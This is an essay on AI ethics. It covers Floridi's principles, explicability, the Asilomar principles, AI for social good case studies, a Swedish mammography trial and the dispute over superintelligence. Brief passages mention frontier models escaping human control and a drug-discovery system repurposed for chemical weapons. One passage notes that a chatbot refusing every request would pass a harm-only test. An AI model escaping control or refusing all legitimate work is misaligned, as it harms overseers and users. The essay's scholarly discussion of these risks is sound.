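The figures here are invented. Each year 200 of the hospital's patients have a cancerous mole, 180 with light skin and 20 with dark skin. Its dermatologists spot 80% of the cancers in each group, or 160 in all. The system would spot 90% of those on light skin but only 60% of those on dark skin, for a total of 174 (162 and 12).

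If the hospital replaces its dermatologists' first look with the system, it will find 14 more cancers a year, which is a reason of beneficence to do so. But it will find four fewer in dark-skinned patients, which is a new harm to a group that may already get worse care. The principles are useful here because they give the hospital a reason to check the results for each group as well as the average. It can then see that it would do better to use the system only for light-skinned patients and leave the others to the dermatologists. It would then find 178 cancers, and neither group would fare worse than before.

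Even so, only one group would gain. A hospital that cared most about sharing benefits equally might wait for a version trained on more varied photographs, and it would miss 18 cancers that it could have found each year it waited. Waiting is underuse only if fairness isn't a good enough reason for it. The framework doesn't rank the principles, and reasonable doctors could disagree.

Under the decide-to-delegate model of autonomy, a dermatologist should be able to overrule the system. But if the system is right more often than the dermatologist, some of those interventions will lead to deaths, and dermatologists who rarely examine a mole themselves will become worse at knowing when to intervene. The patient's autonomy matters too. The hospital decides to delegate, and a patient who would rather have a human look first needs to know that there is a choice.

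### Does a diagnosis need an explanation?

On explicability, Robbins would let the hospital go ahead even if nobody could say why the system flagged a particular mole. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. His daughter, for example, owes him an explanation when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. Dermatologists find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to, because flagging one leads only to a biopsy.

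Robbins adds that a general demand for explanations would deprive people of useful tools. A system that monitors emergency calls detected cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds sooner. The operators were better off with the system even though its results couldn't be explained.

His third objection is that anyone who can use an explanation has no need for machine learning, in which a system finds its own patterns in data. An explanation is useful only to someone who knows which reasons are acceptable, and that person could write those reasons into an ordinary program.

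The first two objections have less force against the committee's recommendation than against broader demands for transparency, since the recommendation covers only systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins responds that a rule with this qualification is about decisions rather than AI. That seems right, but it is a reason to reword the principle, not to drop it. He also makes the mole case look easier than it is. A biopsy follows when the system flags a mole, but if the system misses a cancer and no doctor takes a second look, the patient goes home untreated.

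The catch-22 is weaker, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A bank manager who learns that a system refused a loan because the applicant lived in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood knows something is wrong, even if she couldn't write a better formula for predicting repayment. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* offers another reply, based on the needs of people who make decisions with AI's help. For example, a dermatologist who disagrees with the system needs some basis for choosing between its judgement and her own.

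Even where an explanation would help, the available methods may not supply a true one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, examine a popular method called LIME. It takes one case, such as a man whose loan application a bank's system has rejected, and builds a simple model that gives the same answer for him. The bank can then tell him that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the simple model matches the bank's system only for cases close to his, so the next applicant would need a different model and would get a different explanation. Babic and colleagues consider such explanations rationalisations made up after the fact.

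They propose that people ask for a justification instead, meaning good moral reasons for how a system's use distributes benefits and harms. Doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. A perfectly transparent program for allocating donor organs would not deserve trust if it ranked patients lower for driving a red sports car.

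This is the better standard for the hospital. The hospital should publish how well the system works on each skin colour and defend its choice of which patients to use it on, and a named person should answer for the results. That keeps the accountability part of explicability while relaxing the requirement that the system be intelligible. Trials offer less assurance about a general-purpose system, because people will use it in situations nobody tested, so understanding how it works would matter much more.

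### What happened to the Asilomar warnings

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles. The committee left out the five on research and counted the other 18, so more than a third of its 47 principles came from a group concerned with existential risk. Floridi and colleagues placed the group's warnings about an AI arms race and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself, perhaps very quickly) under non-maleficence, alongside privacy. They also placed there the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities".

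This summary leaves out a good deal of the original. The arms race in the original is specifically in lethal autonomous weapons. The committee omitted some principles, including number 5, under which rival developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Under "capability caution", people should avoid "strong assumptions" about how capable AI can become, because experts disagree. That principle is not a call to limit AI, and it counts against anyone who is sure that superintelligence will never arrive. The committee cites the phrase "common good" under beneficence, but in the original it is the title of a principle that superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity".

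The most important omission is principle 21, which requires efforts against AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", to be in proportion to their expected impact. The committee's discussion of non-maleficence doesn't mention it. Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight million deaths. Anyone who follows principle 21 has to give such a risk an enormous share of attention, while someone who knows only that AI should do no harm could reasonably spend the same effort on data protection.

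The committee's framework also gives no special treatment to irreversible harms. Balancing principles case by case works well when people can learn from a bad decision, as the hospital can from its first year's results. This approach is poorly suited to the situation Ord describes, in which people might not survive their first serious mistake to learn from it.

A sensible priority rule for the framework would limit the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, require developers to stay below that limit whatever the benefits, and leave everything else to case-by-case judgement. A rule against any increase in catastrophic risk would be unworkable. Almost any advance in AI might raise the risk by some tiny amount, so the rule could forbid the mole detector. Bioethics has good reason not to rank its principles, since doctors who always put avoiding harm before doing good could hardly ever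 operate. People would still disagree about how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the limit would change nothing for the hospital, and Floridi would give up little by accepting it if he is right that superintelligence isn't coming.

### Recommendations and enforcement

The committee followed its principles with 20 recommendations to European policymakers and others, which it sorted into four kinds.

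- **Assess** (three recommendations). Governments should check whether civil courts can put right the harm that AI does, and consult the public on which decisions nobody should delegate to it.
- **Develop** (eight). The EU should create an agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs. People with a grievance should have somewhere to take it, such as an AI ombudsperson, and some kinds of AI should carry compulsory liability insurance.
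- **Incentivise** (six). The EU should fund AI that is socially preferable and good for the environment, and pay for special zones with lighter rules where developers can test systems.
- **Support** (three). People who work with data and AI should have codes of conduct like those of doctors and lawyers, and schools should teach computer science as a basic subject.

The agency comes closest to a risk-first policy. Companies can't sell a medicine in Europe until regulators have judged it safe and effective, and Hendrycks and colleagues want something similar for AI in high-risk settings. But an agency that supervises products would act too late if a system caused harm during training or inside the company that built it. Courts, ombudspersons and insurers act after the harm, and no insurer can compensate for human extinction. None of the 20 recommendations would limit how capable a system may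 become.

The five principles became better known than the 20 recommendations, and critics asked what principles could achieve by themselves. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the comparison with medicine fails for four reasons. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to pursue it, while AI companies owe their first duty to shareholders. Doctors have centuries of professional norms, which they revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. They also use tested methods for putting principles into practice, including ethics committees and case precedents. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas most software engineers need no licence.

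Mittelstadt thinks that without these supports, agreement on principles conceals disagreement. People who all favour fairness can still disagree about what it requires, as the hospital's choice between finding 178 cancers and ensuring equal treatment shows. Mittelstadt also cites evidence that codes alone do little. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's ethics code hardly affected the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

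The evidence on codes is the strongest part of the case against the framework, but it counts only against relying on principles alone, and the AI4People committee also asked for an agency, redress and corporate review boards. Mittelstadt accepts that a principled approach could succeed if it led to regulation that puts people's vital interests first. Floridi and Cowls say that the EU's expert group largely adopted their framework, and the group's guidelines fed into the AI Act, so the principles did help to produce law, though this doesn't show that the law is strong enough.

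Mittelstadt's objections apply equally to the Asilomar principles. More than 5,700 people have signed them, but signing requires nothing of a developer. The text also appears in a California Legislature resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The Future of Life Institute has since moved on to calling for a pause and a prohibition.

A related charge is ethics washing, or using ethical language to look good or keep regulators away. Floridi (2019) himself warns in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* against "ethics shopping", "bluewashing" (the digital version of greenwashing) and "ethics lobbying", in which companies promote self-regulation to delay or weaken laws. His own work is open to suspicion because Facebook and Google were among his funders, as he and Cowls disclose, and the AI4People paper had co-authors from IBM and the technology trade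 association DigitalEurope. These ties don't make the principles wrong, but they are a reason to check whether the recommendations spare the industry. Several don't, including those for compulsory insurance and a supervisory agency.

Recent assessments suggest that the problem persists. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes a continuing gap between principles and practice, and cites scholars who warn that companies can publish an ethics statement in place of real accountability. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports that developers generally understand at least some of the ethical implications of their work but feel pressure to put performance and innovation first.

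### Ethics beyond the law

Even if principles need law behind them, Floridi (2018) argues in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* that law can't replace them. He compares the law to the rules of a game, which players can obey while still playing badly. Compliance is necessary, but a society also has to choose the best of the actions that the law allows.

Floridi therefore distinguishes two kinds of ethics. Hard ethics is moral argument that helps to make or change the law, such as the argument that helped to end apartheid. It can require people to break the law, which Floridi calls the Rosa Parks Principle, after the Black American who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics concerns what people should do beyond what the law requires, without breaking it or trying to change it. Here "ought implies may", so nobody has a duty to do anything illegal. If the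 law lets the hospital buy its system without publishing the results for each skin colour, soft ethics is the reason to publish them anyway.

Critics of voluntary principles sometimes overlook that soft ethics works only on top of decent law. Floridi says it is the wrong approach where governments and companies disregard human rights, and he names China, North Korea and Russia. The same reasoning should apply to a field that the law barely covers. If no statute deals with the risk that a frontier model causes a catastrophe, a company can go beyond its legal duties by doing very little, so hard ethics is needed first. Campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence are practising hard ethics in Floridi's sense, whatever he thinks of their aim.

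He disagrees with them, however, about speed. He argues that people fear the pace of digital change because they lack a sense of direction, and that "the solution is not to slow down" but to decide together where to go. The more they like the destination, he says, the faster they will want to get there. This overlooks how long collective decisions take. If a society moves fast while it is still debating its direction, it may lose some options before it has chosen among them.

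### From principles to tests

Researchers have tried to make the principles precise enough to test. *Ethics Testing* (2026) starts from a list of 17 principles and proposes that testers turn each one into a set of criteria. For "beneficence/non-maleficence", the criteria are the entries in an existing classification of harmful content, such as doxing (publishing someone's private details). Testers can then measure how much of the principle they have covered. For example, testing a chatbot for 30 entries in a 40-entry classification would give 75% coverage.

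This answers part of Mittelstadt's complaint, because a developer can fail such a test. But it treats beneficence and non-maleficence as one principle, summarized as "Do no harm", and so loses the distinction Floridi's case depends on. A chatbot that refused every request would pass, because harms are easier to list than benefits that people never received. To measure those missed benefits, testers would have to do what the hospital did when it counted the cancers its dermatologists were missing without the system.

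## Projects that count as AI for social good

Few real projects have a count like the hospital's, so it is often hard to know how much good they do. Floridi's argument depends on there being many beneficial uses of AI that work. He and his colleagues have tried to establish what qualifies as AI for social good, what makes such projects succeed, and how common they are.

### A definition and 27 cases

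Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, wanted to prevent failures that better design would have avoided, as well as missed opportunities. Their example of a failure is IBM's cancer software. Its developers trained it on synthetic patient data and American medical protocols, so it struggled with the messy records of real patients. It gave wrong diagnoses and bad treatment advice, and doctors rejected it. Another IBM system, built to identify biological mechanisms, helped engineering students solve design problems, but this success was accidental, so nobody knew how to repeat it.

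Floridi's group defines AI for social good very broadly. A project needs only to reduce a problem harming people or nature, or to enable socially preferable or sustainable development. A drug company's software for discovering cancer treatments would qualify, whatever the treatments cost. So would a system that solved one problem and caused another, although the group warns that new harms can offset a project's benefits. In 2021 the group added the condition that a project must not introduce new harms or worsen inequality.

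Floridi and his co-authors searched five academic databases for cases between October 2018 and May 2019. They combined "social good" and terms for AI with words for areas such as healthcare, education and climate change. They selected 27 projects, some successful and some not, and chose seven of these as the most representative. Projects were chosen partly for their potential to corroborate the proposed factors.

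Cases chosen in this way can illustrate a theory but can't test it. A test would compare projects that followed the advice with projects that ignored it. The seven factors are therefore best read as informed advice. The paper's fairly mild claim is that designers should consider every factor and leave one out only for a clear and morally defensible reason.

### The seven factors

Each factor applies at least one of the AI4People principles. The table gives the paper's name for each factor, what it requires, and a real or hypothetical example of the kind of failure it should prevent.

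| Factor | What designers should do | A failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, then test in steps from the lab outwards | Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users after its release and began repeating their abuse |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Keep mere correlations from distorting decisions, and limit, where appropriate, what people know about how inputs affect results | A teacher whose record depends on how many pupils the software rates as high-risk could inflate their maths grades |
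| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Consult the people the system affects, and let users ignore or change its advice | Patients could abandon a reminder system that interrupts them too often |
| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain results in terms the recipient understands, and by default make the system's purpose known | Shelter workers could lose trust in software whose choices seem to make no sense |
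| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Use personal data only as far as people's consent allows | A British hospital trust gave Google DeepMind patients' details without adequately informing them |
| Situational fairness | Remove traits such as ethnicity from the data where they are irrelevant, and keep them where they help to include or protect people | Police software could learn from biased arrest records and lead to more biased arrests |
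| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people free to decide what things mean | Software that predicts how courts will read the word "violation" could end up fixing its meaning, which is a judge's job |

The last factor, "semanticisation", is the hardest to test. Floridi uses the word for giving meaning to things and making sense of them. His example of doing this well is software that reminds people with Alzheimer's disease to take their medicine. Nagging a patient can damage the carer's relationship with them, so the software gives the reminders instead, which leaves carers more time to keep patients company.

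The factors can conflict. A clear explanation of how a system works also shows people how to game it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, phone records might have helped epidemiologists track the disease, but worries about users' privacy and the records' value to competitors delayed their release. The delay may have been underuse, though not from ignorance or panic. Floridi and colleagues call the privacy concerns valid but don't say whether the delay was right.

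Sometimes better design removes the conflict between privacy and performance. Researchers who wanted to check whether hospital staff cleaned their hands used depth images, which record shapes without showing who anyone is. They lost some visual detail, but their system still outperformed existing methods.

### Planning patrols against poachers

One of the seven representative cases is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, which suggests patrol routes to rangers. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

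A simple example with invented numbers shows why that helps. Each day a team of rangers can guard either a waterhole or a forest. Poachers take 10 animals at an unguarded waterhole, 5 in an unguarded forest, and none where the rangers are. If the team always guards the waterhole, the poachers learn to go to the forest and take 5 a day. The team does better by being unpredictable. If it guards the waterhole with probability *p*, poachers can expect 10(1 − *p*) animals there and 5*p* in the forest. They will go wherever they expect more, so the team should make the two equal:

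10(1 − *p*) = 5*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

The poachers then expect about 3.3 animals a day wherever they go.

Now suppose a ridge blocks the way, and the team reaches the waterhole on only half the days it tries. Under the same plan, it guards the waterhole one day in three, and poachers there can expect 6.7 animals. The supposedly optimal plan is now worse than heading for the waterhole every day, which would hold them to 5.

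The developers of PAWS wrongly assumed fairly flat ground without serious obstacles, so the software misjudged which routes were best. They found the error only by testing in the field, and a simulation built on the same assumption would have missed it. This is why Floridi and his co-authors want designers to begin in protected settings, widen the tests gradually, and be ready to stop as soon as something goes wrong. They add that such tests can show that a system is untrustworthy but can never prove it trustworthy, because nobody can try it in every situation.

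PAWS also couldn't offer an alternative when something blocked a suggested route, and rangers who went a different way had to stop using it altogether. The paper recommends letting users reject one piece of advice and still receive the next. Both lessons are useful for improving routes, but better routes are not by themselves evidence that poachers killed fewer animals.

### Choosing whom to teach about HIV

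In another project, researchers built a system to choose which young people homeless shelters should teach about HIV. The shelters can't teach everyone, so the system picks those most likely to spread the knowledge among their friends. The most popular people are often not the best choice, because they may share the same friends. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same six friends, while Cleo has three friends whom neither of them knows. Teaching Ana and Ben reaches six others, but teaching Ana and Cleo reaches nine.

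Shelter workers found the system's choices counter-intuitive when they saw them on a map of the network, because they assumed the best-connected people were always the right ones to teach. The researchers considered three ways of explaining a choice: the calculation of expected benefit behind it, the person's connections, or the educational purpose it served. After trying different explanations on users, they chose the educational one. They also considered giving more familiar reasons, such as how central a person was in the network, instead of the calculation that determined the choice.

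Floridi and his co-authors present this as a good example of fitting an explanation to its audience. But the system often picks people who are not central, so a reason based on centrality could be false. The explanation would then sound right without being the reason for the decision, which is the defect Babic and colleagues found in LIME. Shelter workers who believed the explanation would also be worse at noticing the system's mistakes.

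In this case, the paper's "receivers" are the shelter workers. The young people, whose friendships the researchers mapped, appear as points in a network, and the paper doesn't discuss what they should know about the system that selects them.

### Matching 108 projects to the UN's goals

Floridi's group at Oxford went on to look for projects on a larger scale. It used the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals as its benchmark, because governments had agreed on them and experts already had ways of measuring progress towards them. The survey ran from July 2018 to November 2020 and included a project only if it met five conditions:

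- It addressed at least one of the 17 goals.
- It used some real form of AI.
- People had built it and used it in the field for at least six months.
- Some document, such as a scientific article, a newspaper report or a website, described its positive impact.
- There was little or no evidence of harmful side effects.

The group left out projects that companies ran alone with entirely proprietary systems. It found 108 that qualified, and every goal had at least one. Health had the most, and climate action came fourth with 28, nearly all based in richer countries. Gender equality, partnerships for the goals, and peace, justice and strong institutions each had fewer than five.

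The survey shows that people on five continents were using AI for all these purposes outside the laboratory, which is evidence that AI for social good is more than a slogan. It provides little evidence of how much good they were doing. A website that describes a project's success may belong to the people who run the project, and the group acknowledged that many benefits were local or at an early stage.

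The database also cannot show how often such projects work, because the group included only projects that appeared to succeed. The same 108 entries could come from 120 attempts, which would be a remarkable success rate, or from 10,000, which would suggest that nearly all such projects fail.

The projects were spread unevenly across the goals. The group suggested that gender equality and strong institutions might be harder to turn into well-defined technical problems than, say, supplying clean water. It also observed that most projects adapted existing AI tools. If so, the choice of projects depends partly on what the tools can do, and a goal may get little attention even where people need help most.

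### The Swedish mammography trial

Much better evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the AI.

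In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk for each mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas highlighted. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, brings together the three analyses of the trial. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

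The final analysis looked at interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These are often more aggressive than the cancers found at screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a reduction that AI achieved. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded.

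They did find a significant difference in sensitivity, the share of all the cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The counts behind those percentages, which ecancer gives, complicate the picture:

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 | 65 more |

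If AI had only caught cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the 76 extra detections should have come with about 76 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 may be slow-growing cancers that would have appeared later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and treating them would do harm for no benefit. Some of the gap may be chance. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

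The trial was also limited to one AI system, one type of mammography machine, one country, and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so even this trial can't show whether the system works equally well for every group, which situational fairness would require.

All the same, this is strong evidence for Floridi's side. A screening service short of radiologists could halve much of their reading without finding fewer cancers, and if its patients and equipment resemble Sweden's, it now needs a good reason not to adopt the system. It would have been harder to accuse such a service of underusing AI in 2020, before anyone had run the trial. Waiting for evidence also delays any benefits, but it differs from refusing out of fear, and a randomised trial reduces the loss because half the participants get the new method at once.

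Risk-first writers also have little reason to object to the trial. The AI has a narrow task, a radiologist reads every image, and even MIRI's draft treaty would permit this use of AI.

### When accurate software fails to help

Other medical systems have done worse. Floridi and his co-authors list predicting septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a use of AI for social good. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already in clinical use, that performed poorly when independent researchers checked it. Given one patient who had sepsis and one who didn't, it rated the right patient as the higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Incremental deployment is meant to prevent such failures, but it only works if someone keeps measuring performance after the launch.

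Even an accurate system may not help the people who use it. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. This result supports Floridi's emphasis on how an intervention reaches its recipient, but it also raises the possibility that some patients would do better if their doctors were less involved.

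Reliance on AI can also weaken skills, as the AI4People committee feared. In a randomised trial, AI support raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But another study found that after AI became routine, doctors working without it detected adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. That study compared results before and after the change without random assignment, so something else may explain the decline. If the effect is real, a hospital that adopts the system needs a plan for when it stops working.

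### Whose good?

Nearly everyone agrees on the aim of breast screening. Critics of AI for social good argue that such agreement is unusual, and that the people who build a system often decide what "good" means without noticing.

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, complains that researchers rely on rough equations such as "crime is bad" and "poverty is bad". As a result, projects with opposite politics get the same label. One project, which Floridi and his co-authors cite as AI for social good, predicts which police officers are at risk of harmful encounters with the public. Another, from a centre at the University of Southern California, classifies crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related. The centre justified that work by citing groups such as ISIS, then applied it to street gangs, using police data that Green calls notoriously biased. Many residents of the affected neighbourhoods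 would consider the result a harm.

Green's *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019) compares the field's approach to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that brings the biggest immediate improvement. Such an algorithm can stop at a result that no single step would improve, even when a much better one exists. In American courts, for instance, many defendants stay in jail before trial because they can't afford bail. Data scientists have proposed software that predicts who will reoffend or fail to appear, so that judges can base detention on risk instead of money. Green would rather end cash bail and pretrial detention, and fears that the software will make detention look scientific and so harder to abolish.

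Green's aims are contestable, since many people think courts should detain some dangerous defendants. The objection that people have to argue about the aim before anyone can call the software good still holds. But the comparison with a greedy algorithm works only where small improvements block larger ones, and finding more breast cancers doesn't make it harder to reform a health service.

Berendt (2018) shows in *AI for the Common Good?!* how the choice of problem determines the solution. If the "drug problem" is that people sell drugs, AI might help police decide where to patrol. The solution is different if the problem is that users die. One group of researchers used data analysis to show that recently released prisoners were especially likely to die of an overdose. They gave out emergency kits containing an antidote, and deaths fell. The technology played a modest part in this success,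 which came from choosing the right problem.

Berendt then examined 99 contributions to four recent events on AI or data science for good. The large majority took their definition of the problem from a partner organisation, such as a city council or health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one described several stakeholder groups helping to define the technical problem. The study was exploratory, and more than half the contributions came from a summit whose presentations were mostly slides with little detail, so some projects may have consulted people without mentioning it. Still, one would expect little wider consultation when the data's owner is the first to define the problem.

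The economics of such projects are also a concern because, as Berendt points out, the people they are meant to help generally don't pay for them. A charity or government agency can keep funding a useless system for years, whereas a shop that sells useless umbrellas loses its customers. According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, the needs of disadvantaged groups may go unaddressed.

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, would abandon the label. In the AI Now Institute's *AI for Good*, an interview published before the 2026 AI summit in India, she argues that ending hunger or widening access to education requires political will and negotiation, which AI can't supply. She thinks the label mainly helps large technology companies look good. She prefers small community projects that make no grand claims, and wants governments to demand sound evidence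 of benefits as well as risks. The mammography trial provides such evidence, but most of the 108 projects in the Oxford database probably would not, because the survey required so little.

### Floridi's answer to the critics

Floridi's definition of AI for social good refers to "socially preferable" developments, so technical success alone doesn't count as good. Several of the seven factors also give people a say in systems that affect them, since designers should consult them and respect users' right to ignore or modify what a system does.

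This rules out some bad projects, but "socially preferable" doesn't specify who decides what is preferable. Consultation can improve a patrol route or a reminder system, but it usually begins after someone has chosen the problem, and Berendt and Green are concerned with that choice. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They leave the question of who may legitimately decide to later research, and say that including several perspectives is likely to be ethically important. They also call sorting projects into "for social good" and "not for social good" "needlessly reductive, not to mention subjective".

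The Sustainable Development Goals are a stronger basis for deciding which projects count, because they come from negotiations between governments rather than from software developers. Floridi's group called them the nearest thing to a worldwide consensus on what people ought to do. But people who agree on a goal can still disagree about what serves it. Goal 16, for example, calls for peace, justice and strong institutions. Someone could argue that both the software that identifies risky police officers and the software that classifies gang crimes serve it.

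Berendt borrows a distinction from political philosophy between substantive accounts of the common good, which list the things that are good for everyone, and procedural accounts, which describe a fair way for people to decide. The UN goals are a substantive list, which is enough for projects on breast cancer. Projects in policing, bail or welfare also need a procedure that gives the people affected the power to reject a project as well as to improve it. Floridi could accept this without giving up much, since he already argues that societies should choose together where technology takes them.

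### Testing for benefit and testing for danger

Before releasing a model, the companies that build frontier AI test whether it could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Floridi's seven factors help designers judge whether a project with a known purpose will serve its known recipients, whereas these tests for extreme harm apply to a model that millions of people may use for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

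The two kinds of test need different evidence. A trial like the Swedish one measures what usually happens, and is nearly useless for detecting very rare harms. If a harm affects none of *n* people, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, or roughly 1 in 18,000 for the 53,043 women in the AI group. A system with 100 million users could stay under that limit and still harm more than 5,000 of them. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, testers can't wait for a case to appear, so they try to provoke the dangerous behaviour themselves.

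Berendt recommends something similar for social projects, called "ethics pen-testing". In penetration testing, or pen-testing, security experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. In ethics pen-testing, people would attack a project's design to find groups it overlooks or ways it could backfire. Both kinds of attack share the limit that Floridi and his co-authors described for safety tests in general, which can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

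A project could do well on all seven factors and still fail a test for extreme harm. Researchers switched a drug-discovery system to designing chemical weapons. Even if its designers had consulted patients, protected their data and explained every result, the system would have been just as easy to repurpose. None of the seven factors requires designers to consider what a stranger could do with their work. Floridi and his co-authors left this out deliberately, saying it was essential and "hopefully self-evident" that such projects should not spread weapons of mass destruction. But it isn't self-evident whether a given system would spread them, and finding out takes specialised tests.

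A model that has passed every test for extreme harm may still give shelter workers bad advice on whom to teach about HIV. If a shelter builds its HIV programme on a frontier model, the developer has to check the model for dangerous abilities before release, because the shelter lacks the access and expertise to do so. The shelter then has to find out whether the young people in the programme learn anything, and those young people should have a say in whether the shelter uses the system at all.

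## The dispute over whether superintelligence is plausible

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities partly because each generation can do more than the last. Risk-first writers worry most about a future system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Floridi has argued since 2015 that no such system is coming, disputing an argument made half a century earlier.

### Good's intelligence explosion

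Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, published the argument in 1965. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The rest follows in three steps:

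1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Much risk-first writing on superintelligence is about that condition.

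The second step follows from the definition, but the third needs more support. A machine might design better than any person and still find it hard to improve itself, and each improvement might be harder than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of capability and each later one adds *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is below 1, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − *k*), which is 20 units when *k* is 0.5 and 100 units when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1.1, fifty redesigns add more than 11,000 units, and the total keeps growing without limit. Good gives no reason in this passage to expect a *k* above 1. But superintelligence doesn't require endless growth, because an explosion that levelled off at 100 units might already have left people far behind.

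### Singularitarians and AItheists

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi treats believers in superintelligence as a church with three dogmas. He calls them Singularitarians, after "singularity", a popular name for the arrival of superintelligence. The dogmas are that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well come to dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make sure it is benign.

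By 2022 the first dogma had become that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". Many more people would accept this weaker claim, including Floridi, who grants that superintelligence is logically possible.

The opposing camp, which Floridi calls the AItheists, holds that computers only manipulate symbols, so there is no real AI and nothing to worry about. Floridi's main example is the American philosopher John Searle, who reviewed one of his books and, Floridi complains, mistook him for a believer in real AI. Floridi agrees with Searle that machines don't think, but he objects that AItheists conclude too much from this, because machines that don't think can still transform work, war, science and people's view of themselves.

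Floridi likes to say that good philosophy is "almost always in the boring middle", including in his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*. His view of AI's importance falls between those of the two camps he calls Singularitarians and AItheists. But he sides with the AItheists on whether superintelligence will arrive, and in 2015 he called the idea "ludicrously implausible".

### Teapots and other possibilities

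Floridi concedes early on that if superintelligence appeared, "then we would be in deep trouble". He adds that people would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. So he and the risk-first writers agree that superintelligence would be dangerous, but disagree about whether it is likely enough to act on.

His main argument separates two uses of the word "could". Someone who already feels unwell and says "I could be sick tomorrow" is describing a real prospect, while someone who says "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being" is describing something that is only logically possible. Similarly, an unknown relative could have died this morning and left you $10 million, but you would be foolish to start spending it. Bertrand Russell's example was a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. The fact that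 nobody can disprove its existence doesn't oblige anyone to take it seriously.

Floridi calls belief in superintelligence "teapotism" and puts the burden of proof on the believers. He says they could meet it by pointing to something in current or foreseeable computer science that makes superintelligence "even remotely plausible". This demand is reasonable, and readers can hold him to it.

Russell's teapot is a good reply to anyone who argues for superintelligence from bare possibility. The comparison is weaker for a technology that people are trying to build. Several of the world's richest companies have spent years on that effort, which is a reason to reconsider whether superintelligence is plausible.

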